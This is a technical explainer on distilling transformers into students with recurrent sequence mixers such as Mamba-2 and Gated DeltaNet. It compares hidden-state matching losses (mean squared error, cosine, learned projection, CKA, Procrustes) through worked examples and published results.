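# Hidden-state alignment between a transformer teacher and a student with a different sequence mixer

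## Hidden states, sequence mixers and distillation

Hidden-state alignment trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the intermediate vectors of another, the teacher. Researchers use it to convert transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, into models with a kind of memory that takes fewer computing resources. The converted model reuses most of the transformer's weights and needs only a small fraction of the data used to train the transformer. After a successful conversion, the student predicts text about as well as the teacher, but it is less clear how closely the two networks resemble each other internally. A close match between their vectors is evidence of resemblance, but what it proves depends on how the match came about.

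A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It looks up a vector of d numbers for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, has 24 blocks. Each block outputs one vector of length d for each token, called the token's hidden state at that depth. For a text of T tokens, the hidden states after one block form a T × d matrix with one row per token. After the last block, an output layer turns each hidden state into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

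Each block has two parts. A sequence mixer moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part (often called an MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, write a transformer block as

$$X_{l} = f_l\big(\mathcal{A}_l(X_{l-1}) + X_{l-1}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_l$ is self-attention, the transformer's sequence mixer, and $f_l$ is the feed-forward part. Attention is the only component that acts across positions. Everything else would work the same way if each token were alone in the world. An engineer can therefore take $\mathcal{A}_l$ out and put in another mixer with the same input and output sizes, and the rest of the block will still run.

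### Softmax attention and recurrent mixers

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$ of length $d_k$, and a value $v_t$ of length $d_v$. It compares the query of token i with the keys of all tokens up to i, and outputs a weighted average of their values:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i^\top k_l)}.$$

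(Real layers usually divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ and run many such "heads" in parallel.) For the whole text, the output is $Y = M(X)V$, where the rows of V are the value vectors and M(X) is the mixing matrix, whose entries depend on the text. Entry (i, j) is the weight of token j's value vector in the output at token i. Each row sums to 1, and the matrix is lower-triangular because the output at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones.

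To go on writing, the model has to keep the key and value of every past token. This store, the key-value cache, grows with the text. A recurrent mixer replaces it with a single matrix $S_t$ of size $d_v \times d_k$, which never grows. Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Priming*, give the general form:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}A_t + v_t B_t, \qquad y_t = S_t\, q_t.$$

The matrix $A_t$ transforms the old memory, and the row vector $B_t$ determines where in the memory the new value goes. The formulation also allows a term that passes the current value straight to the output. The older literature on recurrent networks also calls $S_t$ a "hidden state", but it differs from the per-token vector between blocks. No part of the model outside the mixer reads $S_t$ directly.

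Recurrent mixers differ mostly in their choice of $A_t$ and $B_t$:

| Mixer | $A_t$ | $B_t$ | Effect on the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | $I$ | $k_t^\top$ | Adds the new value, forgets nothing |
| Mamba-2 | $\gamma_t I$ | $k_t^\top$ | Fades everything equally, then adds |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\gamma_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | $\beta_t k_t^\top$ | Fades everything, erases what the current key pointed to, then writes |

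The layer computes the scalars $\gamma_t$ and $\beta_t$, both between 0 and 1, from the current token.

Linear attention is the simplest of these. Adding $v_t k_t^\top$ to the memory stores the value under its key, and a later query that resembles the key retrieves the value. The original version from Katharopoulos and colleagues also passed queries and keys through a fixed function (a "feature map") and divided the output by a running total so that the weights summed to 1. Later formulations often drop both steps. No finite feature map exactly reproduces the exponential in softmax attention, so replacing softmax attention with linear attention changes the computation.

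A memory of width $d_k$ can hold at most $d_k$ mutually orthogonal keys. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) points out that collisions are unavoidable once the text is longer than that. Mamba-2, a state-space model (SSM), is a recurrent mixer that compresses the past into a state of fixed size. It makes room by fading the whole memory, so it can't forget one association without weakening all of them. Gated DeltaNet adds a more selective step. Its update removes a share $\beta_t$ of $S_{t-1}k_t$, the value the memory currently returns for the new key, and then writes the new value in its place.

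The choice of rule affects retrieval accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could find a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of filler. Mamba-2 scored 56.2%, Gated DeltaNet scored 92.2%, and a version with the selective erase but no fading scored 18.6%.

Although a recurrent mixer never compares tokens pair by pair, it too applies a mixing matrix. Substituting the update rule into itself, step by step, gives

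$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad M_{ij} = B_j\, A_{j+1} \cdots A_i\, q_i,$$

with no A factors at all when i = j. For Mamba-2 the entry is $(\gamma_{j+1}\cdots\gamma_i)\, k_j^\top q_i$, the familiar query-key product times all the fading that has happened since token j. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, developed this view, in which attention and SSMs are both multiplications by a T × T lower-triangular matrix. They differ in which matrices they can produce. Every contribution from the past has to squeeze through a state of fixed size in the recurrent case, a restriction that a quantity called the Hankel rank makes precise.

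### A three-token example

In a small example, three tokens have keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), queries (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and scalar values 1, 2 and 4. The third token has the same key as the first, and its query is meant to retrieve whatever is stored under that key.

For softmax attention, the third query scores 1, 0 and 1 against the three keys. The exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 6.44, so the weights are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The full calculation is

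$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.50 & 0.50 & 0 \\ 0.42 & 0.16 & 0.42 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1.5 \\ 2.42 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Now run Mamba-2 on the same vectors with $\gamma_t = 0.5$ throughout. The memory here is a row of two numbers. After the first token it is (1, 0). The second token halves that and adds 2 in the second slot, giving (0.5, 2). The third halves again and adds 4 in the first slot, giving (4.25, 1). Reading out with the three queries gives 1, 2.5 and 4.25. The mixing matrix leads to the same numbers:

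$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2.5 \\ 4.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The 0.25 in the corner is the first token's contribution after being halved twice. The rows do not sum to 1. The second token has a score of zero, so it contributes nothing to the third output, whereas softmax gave it a weight of 0.16.

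The other two rules change the last row. Under linear attention, the row is (1, 0, 1) and the output is 5, the sum of both values stored under the repeated key. Under Gated DeltaNet, with both scalars at their upper limit of 1, the row is (0, 0, 1) and the output is 4, because the layer erases the old value before writing the new one.

### Learning from a teacher's outputs

The standard way to train a student on a teacher is to match the final probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its usual form. If $z_w$ is the logit for option w, the softened probability is

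$$p(w) = \frac{\exp(z_w/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)},$$

where the temperature τ is normally 1 and higher values spread the probability more evenly. For a language model, logit distillation then minimises the gap between teacher and student at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p^{\text{teacher}}_t(w)\,\log\frac{p^{\text{teacher}}_t(w)}{p^{\text{student}}_t(w)}.$$

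This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Some researchers use the cross-entropy instead, which differs only by a term that does not depend on the student. Researchers who combine this loss with ordinary training on correct answers multiply it by τ², because its gradients shrink by that factor as the temperature τ rises.

Distillation is useful because the relative probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers carry information about how it generalises. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. In one test, Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It made 146 errors when trained on its own, and 74 when also trained to match the outputs of a large network, which made 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias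 term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities and leaves it free to compute them in any way. This freedom is convenient when the student is small, but it can make training harder because every layer has to learn from a signal at the output.

### Matching layers in the middle

Difficulty in training was the original reason for matching intermediate layers. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted image classifiers that were deeper and thinner than their teachers, and found such networks hard to train. They took the output of the teacher's middle layer as a "hint" and trained the lower half of the student to predict it:

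$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert h^{\text{teacher}} - r(h^{\text{student}}) \big\rVert^2.$$

The function r is a small trainable layer that maps the student's narrower vectors to the width of the teacher's. After the hint stage, the whole student was trained on the teacher's outputs. On a fixed budget of about 30 million multiplications per image, ordinary training failed beyond 5 layers and output distillation failed beyond 7, while training with hints worked for networks of 13 layers. On handwritten digits, the same student architecture had an error rate of 1.9% with ordinary training, 0.65% with output distillation and 0.51% with hints added, slightly better than the teacher's 0.55%.

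Romero and colleagues attribute the hint's benefit to a better starting point. The second phase of training was the same with or without the hint, so the hint helped by providing initial weights from which gradient descent could succeed. Under this explanation, the finished student need not compute the way the teacher does, and a student that ends up more accurate than its teacher evidently computes something different.

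*TinyBERT* (Jiao, Yin and colleagues, 2019) brought the idea to transformers. It compressed BERT, a 12-layer model for language understanding, into a student with 4 layers and hidden states of 312 numbers instead of 768. Two losses trained the student's four layers to match every third layer of the teacher. One compared the raw attention scores of the two networks. The other was the mean squared error between $H^{\text{student}}W_h$ and $H^{\text{teacher}}$, where $H$ is the matrix of hidden states and $W_h$ is a trained matrix that maps the student's hidden states to the teacher's width.

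The full method averaged 75.6 on the development tasks. The average fell to 72.9 without the hidden-state loss, 71.0 without the attention loss, and 56.3 without either. Jiao and colleagues attribute the largest drop to poor initialisation, because without layer matching nothing trained the student's transformer layers during the first stage of the procedure. The 2.7-point drop from removing only the hidden-state loss is therefore a better guide to what matching hidden states added.

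### Why convert a trained transformer

FitNets and TinyBERT made networks smaller, while conversion usually keeps the network about the same size and changes its sequence mixer.

One reason to convert a trained transformer is that it takes far fewer tokens than pre-training a new model. Qwen3-8B, an open transformer from Alibaba, was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made recurrent-attention versions of it with fewer than 150 billion, under 0.5% of that. At a smaller scale, Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, turned Phi-1.5 into a Mamba-2 model with 3 billion tokens. They used a staged procedure called MOHAWK, which matches mixing matrices and block outputs before logits. The student averaged 62.6% on six language tasks, compared with 64.9% for its teacher and 59.6% for a Mamba-2 model of similar size trained from scratch on 315 billion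 tokens. These token counts exclude the teacher's own training, so the savings depend on already having a good transformer.

A recurrent mixer also avoids attention's growing key-value cache. With keys and values of length 128, a common size, one attention head adds 256 numbers to its cache for every token. The matrix $S_t$ of a recurrent head with the same dimensions always holds 16,384 numbers, as many as the cache for 64 tokens. At a context of 128K tokens, the cache is about 2,000 times larger than $S_t$.

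Such a large saving comes with worse exact recall, so many conversions replace only some of the attention layers. The result is a hybrid, a model that uses both softmax attention and recurrent or linear mixers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced half the attention layers of the larger Qwen3-32B, which roughly halved its memory use and raised its generation speed by up to 2.3 times. On reasoning benchmarks, the hybrid stayed within about 1% of the original transformer after the same further training. Bick and colleagues kept only 4 of Phi-1.5's 24 attention layers and lost 1.2 points on average over five tasks.

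### What stays the same

The parts of the transformer that conversion keeps are the most interesting to people who study how networks work inside. Chattopadhyay and colleagues copy the token embeddings, normalisation layers, feed-forward parts and output layer from the transformer, and initialise the new mixers from the old query, key and value weights. Goomba Lab's *Cross-Architecture Distillation Part I*, a companion post to the work on Phi-1.5, explains that researchers suspect the copied components hold much of what a language model knows. Bick and colleagues could freeze the feed-forward weights during the last stage of training with little loss of performance.

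Frozen weights copied from the teacher constrain the student to use the teacher's hidden-state space. A feed-forward layer has learned to respond to particular directions in its input vectors, so the new mixer that feeds it has to produce outputs along those directions. Researchers can therefore compare the two models by subtracting one hidden state from the other. Networks trained separately don't share coordinates, so comparing them first requires a map from one set of vectors to the other. The constraint is weaker when the final stage trains every weight, as in *Priming*, because the copied weights can then change.

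Conversion is therefore close to a controlled experiment in which only the mixer changes. But the new mixer can produce the same output as the teacher's attention while weighting the tokens differently. In the three-token example, softmax attention gave the second token an output of 1.5 by weighting the values 1 and 2 equally. The weights (1.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1) also give 1.5. Softmax can't produce either pair, because its weights are positive and sum to 1, but a recurrent mixer has no such constraint. With the weights (1.5, 0), a student could match its teacher's hidden state at the second token exactly while taking nothing from that token. Longer value vectors leave fewer possible weightings, but once a token can draw on more than $d_v$ tokens, infinitely many rows of weights give exactly the same output.

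## Measuring and penalising the distance between two hidden states

Only some differences between two hidden states affect what the rest of the network can compute. Rotating every vector at one depth changes all the numbers, but a next layer trained on the rotated vectors can still compute exactly what it did before. This isn't true if the next layer's weights are copied instead of trained. Distance measures differ in which changes they treat as harmless.

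$H$ is the N × d matrix of the teacher's hidden states at a given layer, with one row $h_t$ for each of N tokens, which may come from many texts. The student's matrix for the same tokens is $\hat H$, with rows $\hat h_t$ of length $\hat d$.

### Coordinate-by-coordinate penalties

When the two widths are equal, the simplest penalty is the mean squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \hat h_t - h_t \rVert^2.$$

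Some researchers leave out the square and average the lengths of the error vectors instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{2} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \hat h_t - h_t \rVert.$$

The squared and unsquared losses are both zero only when the match is exact, but their gradients differ. If $e$ is the error at one token, the gradient of $\lVert e\rVert^2$ is $2e$, which shrinks as the match improves. The gradient of $\lVert e\rVert$ is $e/\lVert e\rVert$, which has length 1 however small the error is. Tokens with unusually large errors therefore dominate training under the squared loss and have much less influence under the unsquared one.

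The cosine loss compares only directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\cos} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{\hat h_t^\top h_t}{\lVert \hat h_t\rVert\,\lVert h_t\rVert}\right).$$

DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, learned from a cosine loss between hidden states. Another method, PKD, scales the hidden states to length 1 and then takes their mean squared error. These losses differ only by a constant factor, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. *Distilling Linguistic Context for Language Model Compression* (2021) nevertheless describes the two as separate methods.

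Scaling matters most when the student has fewer layers than the teacher. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (Guigon, Dixon and Sander, 2026) found that hidden states in Gemma 3 models grow strongly in magnitude from layer to layer. At the middle layer, the mean squared magnitude was about 300,000 in the teacher and 100,000 in a shallower model of the same family. An unscaled loss would push the shallower model's hidden states towards a magnitude they do not naturally reach. A converted transformer usually keeps all its layers, so it needs this correction less.

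### A learned projection for unequal widths

None of these losses is defined when the student's vectors are shorter than the teacher's. The usual remedy is a trained matrix $W$ like TinyBERT's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proj}} = \min_{W}\ \frac{1}{Nd}\,\lVert \hat H W - H \rVert_F^2.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Researchers usually train $W$ together with the student by gradient descent, and they discard it after training.

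The projection makes the loss much more permissive. If an invertible linear map rotates, stretches or shears the student's hidden states, a new $W$ can undo the change and the loss stays the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such measures, reports a disagreement over whether this is desirable. Some researchers argue that it is, because a following linear layer could undo the map anyway. Others reply that training by gradient descent does depend on such maps, and that the permissiveness becomes absurd when there are fewer tokens than dimensions. In that case, a linear map can send any linearly independent set of student vectors exactly onto any targets, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the student's states resemble the teacher's.

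### Comparing relations among tokens

Similarity-based penalties avoid the problem of width by never comparing a student vector with a teacher vector directly. They start from the Gram matrix $K = HH^\top$, an N × N table whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of the hidden states at tokens i and j. The student's Gram matrix $\hat K = \hat H\hat H^\top$ has the same size whatever the student's width. The Gram-matrix distance is the difference between the two:

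$$D_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert \hat K - K\rVert_F.$$

Rotating all the student's vectors together leaves their inner products unchanged, so it leaves this distance unchanged too. Scaling or shifting them does not.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also removes the effects of scale and shift. In its common linear form, the first step is to subtract the mean of each column, which gives centred matrices $H_c$ and $\hat H_c$ with Gram matrices $K_c$ and $\hat K_c$. Then

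$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_c, \hat K_c\rangle}{\lVert K_c\rVert_F\,\lVert \hat K_c\rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert \hat H_c^\top H_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H_c^\top H_c\rVert_F\,\lVert \hat H_c^\top \hat H_c\rVert_F},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. As Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Centered Kernel Alignment in Knowledge Distillation*, CKA is the cosine between two Gram matrices read as long vectors. It is to the Gram-matrix distance what the cosine loss is to squared error. The second form of the formula is cheaper when there are many tokens, because it needs only matrices as large as the hidden states are wide.

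CKA is informative only when there are many more tokens than dimensions. For unrelated random vectors, it is about $1/\sqrt{(1+N/d)(1+N/\hat d)}$ rather than zero. With $N=256$ tokens and widths $d=1{,}000$ and $\hat d=500$, it is about 0.73.

The Procrustes distance first looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings the student closest to the teacher, and measures what is left:

$$D_{\text{Proc}} = \min_{Q}\lVert \hat H Q - H\rVert_F = \left(\lVert \hat H\rVert_F^2 + \lVert H\rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert H^\top \hat H\rVert_*\right)^{1/2}.$$

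The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The right-hand expression also works when the widths differ, and is equivalent to padding the narrower vectors with zeros before rotating them. Its drawback is the added computation, since every training step needs a singular value decomposition.

The table lists which changes to the student's hidden states leave each measure unchanged.

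| Measure | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Shift | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, unsquared L2 | no | no | no | no |
| Cosine loss | no | yes | no | no |
| Learned projection | yes | yes | if the map has a bias term | yes |
| Gram-matrix distance | yes | no | no | no |
| CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | no | no |

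Klabunde and colleagues classify linear regression, the measure behind the learned projection, as sensitive to invertible linear maps, because they require the score to stay the same when such a map is applied to either network's hidden states. Stretching the teacher's hidden states changes the projection loss, since errors along the stretched direction then count for more.

### An example with four points

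Suppose the teacher's hidden states for four tokens are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). One student's hidden states are these points rotated by 90°. A second student's are stretched along the first axis, to (±2, 0) and (0, ±1). A third student's are the teacher's vectors doubled.

For the stretched student, $\hat H^\top H$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 2, whose squares sum to 20. The teacher's own matrix $H^\top H$ has diagonal entries 2 and 2, and the student's has 8 and 2. CKA is therefore $20/(\sqrt{8}\sqrt{68}) \approx 0.86$. For Procrustes, the squared lengths add up to 10 + 4 and the singular values to 6, so the distance is $\sqrt{14-12}\approx 1.41$. The same calculations for all three students give:

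| Student | Squared error per point | Cosine loss | Loss after projection | Gram-matrix distance | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 90° | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stretched | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.86 | 1.41 |
| Doubled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.49 | 1 | 2 |

The rotated student scores worst by squared error, the stretched one by CKA, and the doubled one by Procrustes distance. The useful ranking depends on which layer receives the hidden states next. A feed-forward layer copied from the teacher would apply its weights for the teacher's first coordinate to the rotated student's first coordinate and compute the wrong output. A newly trained layer could learn to undo all three changes.

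### Which penalties preserve the teacher's geometry

Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Through Geometry-Aware Representational Alignment*, argue that distillation should preserve the inner products among the teacher's vectors. They scale all vectors to length 1 and call a student perfectly aligned when the distance between its Gram matrix, which contains these inner products, and the teacher's is zero. They then ask which other losses guarantee perfect alignment when those losses reach zero.

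A learned projection can reach zero loss even when the teacher's and student's Gram matrices differ. If $\hat H W = H$, the teacher's Gram matrix is $\hat H WW^\top \hat H^\top$. When the student's vectors span their whole space, this equals the student's Gram matrix only if $WW^\top$ is the identity. The stretched student, for example, has zero projection loss but a Gram-matrix distance of 6. Scaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't fix this, because a linear map can still widen a 60° angle to 90°. One remedy is to restrict $W$ to matrices that preserve lengths and angles. *VkD* (Miles, Elezi and Deng, 2024) introduces an orthogonal projection layer of this kind for distillation. The restriction makes the projection loss very close to Procrustes.

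The Procrustes distance passes the test because it is zero exactly when the Gram-matrix distance is zero. Two sets of points have identical inner products exactly when a rotation or reflection maps one onto the other. If the student is narrower than the teacher, a perfect match requires the teacher's vectors to lie in a subspace whose dimension is at most the student's width.

The theorem about CKA is weaker than it looks. Bhattarai and colleagues start from a student and teacher that match perfectly and replace the teacher's Gram matrix $K$ with

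$$\tilde K = (1-\varepsilon)K + \varepsilon J,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of all ones and $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. They state that 1 − CKA is then at most $\varepsilon$, while the Gram-matrix distance is $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\lVert K-J\rVert_F$. The second figure contains a slip. The difference $\tilde K - K$ is $\varepsilon(J-K)$, and a constant comes out of a norm unchanged, so the distance is $\varepsilon\lVert K-J\rVert_F$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the published value is ten times too large.

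The new Gram matrix belongs to the points $(\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,h_t,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon})$, which are the old points shrunk by a common factor and shifted by the same amount along one new axis. Centring removes the shift, so $J$ vanishes and leaves $(1-\varepsilon)K$. The constant factor does not affect CKA, which stays at exactly 1 for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. The theorem therefore shows that CKA is invariant to scale and shift, as its designers intended.

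The result also fails without centring. The proof needs an upper bound on the size of $\tilde K$ but uses a lower bound. For unit vectors spread evenly over 768 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, uncentred CKA is about 0.31, so 1 − CKA is about 0.69, which exceeds the claimed bound of 0.1. A centred CKA of exactly 1 does guarantee that the two sets of points have the same shape, up to rotation, scale and shift, so its weakness lies in scores slightly below 1.

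A synthetic test by Bhattarai and colleagues shows that weakness more directly. The teacher was a set of 22,026 random, nearly orthogonal vectors in 1,000 dimensions (inner products of at most 0.2), and the student was a random projection of them to 500 dimensions. They adjusted the student's vectors directly by gradient descent on each loss separately, then estimated how many were still nearly orthogonal. Procrustes and the Gram-matrix distance preserved the most, and Procrustes was steadier. Under the CKA loss, the number fell considerably even though the loss was close to zero. The learned projection gave poor and noisy results.

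The setup disadvantaged the two losses that performed worst. Training used batches of 256 vectors in 500 dimensions, where a linear map can fit any targets and CKA is high even for unrelated vectors. The evaluation measure, near-perpendicular pairs, is also a property of the Gram matrix, which two of the four losses match directly. The test still shows that a student can reach a high CKA on each batch without the structure that the teacher has over the whole dataset.

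The results on real language models are less clear. Bhattarai and colleagues distilled the 24-layer BERT-large into a narrower 6-layer student on three language-understanding tasks. The student scored 56.0 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, when all its layers were matched with Procrustes. The scores reported for CKA and a learned projection were 50.2 and 46.5, but these are identical to published scores for 12-layer students of a different teacher, BERT-base, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

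A fairer comparison matched only the middle layers and kept everything else fixed:

| Training signal | CoLA | RTE | MRPC (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 51.02 | 61.73 | 81.6 |
| Answers and teacher's logits | 51.52 | 63.89 | 81.3 |
| Answers, logits and CKA | 52.04 | 64.62 | 81.3 |
| Answers, logits and Procrustes | 54.97 | 65.70 | 83.5 |
| Logits and CKA | 52.03 | 64.62 | 81.1 |
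| Logits and Procrustes | 51.03 | 63.37 | 79.1 |

Students trained with Procrustes score higher when they also see the correct answers, and those trained with CKA score higher on all three tasks when they don't. Some of the gaps are tiny. On RTE, Procrustes leads CKA by 1.08 points, which is three of the 277 examples in the development set. The significance tests compared each student with the one trained on answers only and did not compare Procrustes with CKA. Students trained only to match hidden states, with no output signal, scored near chance on most measures.

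The same pattern appears in a larger test, which trained a 1.3-billion-parameter student from Meta's OPT family to follow instructions, using a 13-billion-parameter teacher and matching only the last layers. On three test sets, scored by overlap with reference answers, CKA reached 11.00, 17.57 and 8.30, and Procrustes reached 11.11, 17.59 and 8.33. The best earlier method without hidden-state matching scored 10.83, 15.50 and 7.34. Both penalties scored higher than that method, by up to about two points, but differed from each other by about a tenth of a point at most.

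### CKA as a distillation loss

CKA entered distillation mainly because it can compare hidden states of different widths. Saha, Bialkowski and Khalifa (2022), in *Distilling Representational Similarity using Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA)*, applied it to image models, partly because CKA is unaffected by uniform scaling. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring*, used −log CKA on BERT's next-to-last layer, but their student was as wide as its teacher.

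The most extensive test in language models is in *Improving Language Model Distillation Through Hidden State Matching* (Dasgupta and Cohn, 2025). Their loss is $1-\sqrt{\mathrm{CKA}}$. A single batch gives a noisy estimate of CKA, so they add up the covariance matrices of several batches before computing the score. They compared this loss with a learned projection and with no hidden-state loss, always using students narrower than their teachers. The table shows some of their results, measured by ROUGE-2 for summarisation and BLEU for translation (higher is better).

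| Student, and how many times smaller than its teacher | Task | No hidden-state loss | Projection | CKA | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 1.8× | Summarisation (XSum) | 20.3 | 20.7 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| BART, 5.5× | Summarisation (XSum) | 13.5 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| mBART, 2.0× | English to Romanian | 23.6 | 24.6 | 26.3 | 27.0 |
| mBART, 5.0× | English to Romanian | 8.8 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 27.0 |
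| Flan-T5, 19.7× | English to Spanish | 25.3 | did not converge | 27.2 | 28.0 |

The projection helped students up to about three times smaller than the teacher and harmed smaller ones, while CKA helped in every case shown. Dasgupta and Cohn conclude that a linear map can't match hidden states that are too dissimilar. That may be part of the explanation, but they also gave all losses the same weight without tuning. CKA's loss can't exceed 1, whereas a squared error has no upper limit and can outweigh the other losses when the match is poor. A smaller weight on the projection loss might have improved some of those runs.

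Tuning the baseline matters too. Guigon and colleagues trained students of 123 and 735 million parameters from random weights, using a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher more than twice as wide. They gave every method the same computing budget and searched the same settings for each. Matching the middle layer through a learned map and then distilling from logits lowered log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.005 to 3.000 for the smaller student and from 2.609 to 2.607 for the larger. On other benchmarks, neither this method nor matching the layer and the logits at the same time was consistently better than distilling from logits alone.

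The small gain appeared mostly at settings where logit distillation did badly. Guigon and colleagues suggest that early matching gives the student a better starting point without changing what it can eventually learn, which is similar to how Romero and colleagues viewed their hints. Guigon and colleagues did not test CKA, so their result counts against learned projections but not necessarily against similarity-based penalties.

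### What a high score can leave out

Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, looked for the causes of high similarity scores by producing them artificially. They took recordings of neurons from five studies of monkeys and other primates, generated random noise of the same shape, and adjusted the noise by gradient descent until its similarity to the recordings was close to the maximum. During this optimisation, they trained a simple classifier to read the experiment's variables from the synthetic data. In two of the studies, the variable was whether the animal had to attend to the colour or the motion of dots on a screen.

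A high score did not ensure that this information was present. In one of those two studies, synthetic data with a CKA near 1 still gave worse classification than the real recordings. The same happened with linear regression, the analogue of a learned projection, when it was fitted without regularisation or held-out data. The threshold for a good score also differed between datasets. On a Procrustes score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 0.5 was enough for one dataset, but another needed more than 0.8.

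The cause is the weight each measure gives to directions of high variance. Let $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ be the variances of the teacher's hidden states along their principal components, the perpendicular directions ordered from most to least variance. Cloos and colleagues replaced the k-th component with random noise of equal variance and derived the resulting scores:

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

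The normalised Bures similarity (NBS), $\lVert H^\top\hat H\rVert_*/(\lVert H\rVert_F\lVert\hat H\rVert_F)$, is a version of Procrustes that ignores scale. Unlike CKA, it does not square the variances.

Suppose one direction has variance 10 and ten others have variance 1 each, so the ten together make up half the total variance. Replacing all ten with noise lowers NBS to 0.5 but CKA only to 100/110, or about 0.91. Mean squared error and squared Procrustes distance behave like NBS here, because both rise in proportion to the variance of the lost directions.

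This is why the synthetic data matched the high-variance directions first as the score rose during optimisation. CKA was already high before the low-variance directions began to match, whereas with Procrustes they began to match much earlier. Cloos and colleagues also tried to make the two scores diverge. On the dataset they used, a high Procrustes score meant that CKA was also high, but Procrustes could still vary when CKA was high. They note that Ding, Denain and Steinhardt had seen the same bias in 2021 when removing principal components from trained networks, and Bhattarai and colleagues interpret their own synthetic test as further evidence of it.

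Training a student with a CKA loss is the same kind of optimisation as the one on brain recordings, with the student's hidden states in place of the noise. The main difference is that a distilled student usually learns from the teacher's outputs too, which encourages it to keep low-variance information that affects predictions. Even so, according to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a student can match its teacher's predictions closely under the usual Kullback–Leibler loss and still lose linear structure in its hidden states.

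*What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (2025) argues that hidden states have meaning only through their effect on the output. This raises a more general objection to every measure here. A direction with large variance may have little effect on later layers, and the output may depend heavily on a direction with small variance. Squared error, CKA and Procrustes all weight directions by how much the vectors vary along them, which is at best a proxy for how much the network uses those directions.

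### Choosing a penalty for a different architecture

A norm-based penalty is the better choice when the student has the teacher's width and copies its weights, as is usual in a conversion. A similarity-based penalty would accept the rotated student from the example, even though its copied layers would receive the wrong inputs. Dasgupta and Cohn left out students of equal width because they considered CKA "pointless" in that case.

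*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) offers some evidence for the simple approach. Its students had 9, 18 and 24 layers, copied at full width from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Adding a normalised squared error on hidden states to logit distillation improved results by 2–3% at every size. The students had fewer layers than the teacher but the same mixers, so the experiment does not show whether the added loss helps when the mixer changes.

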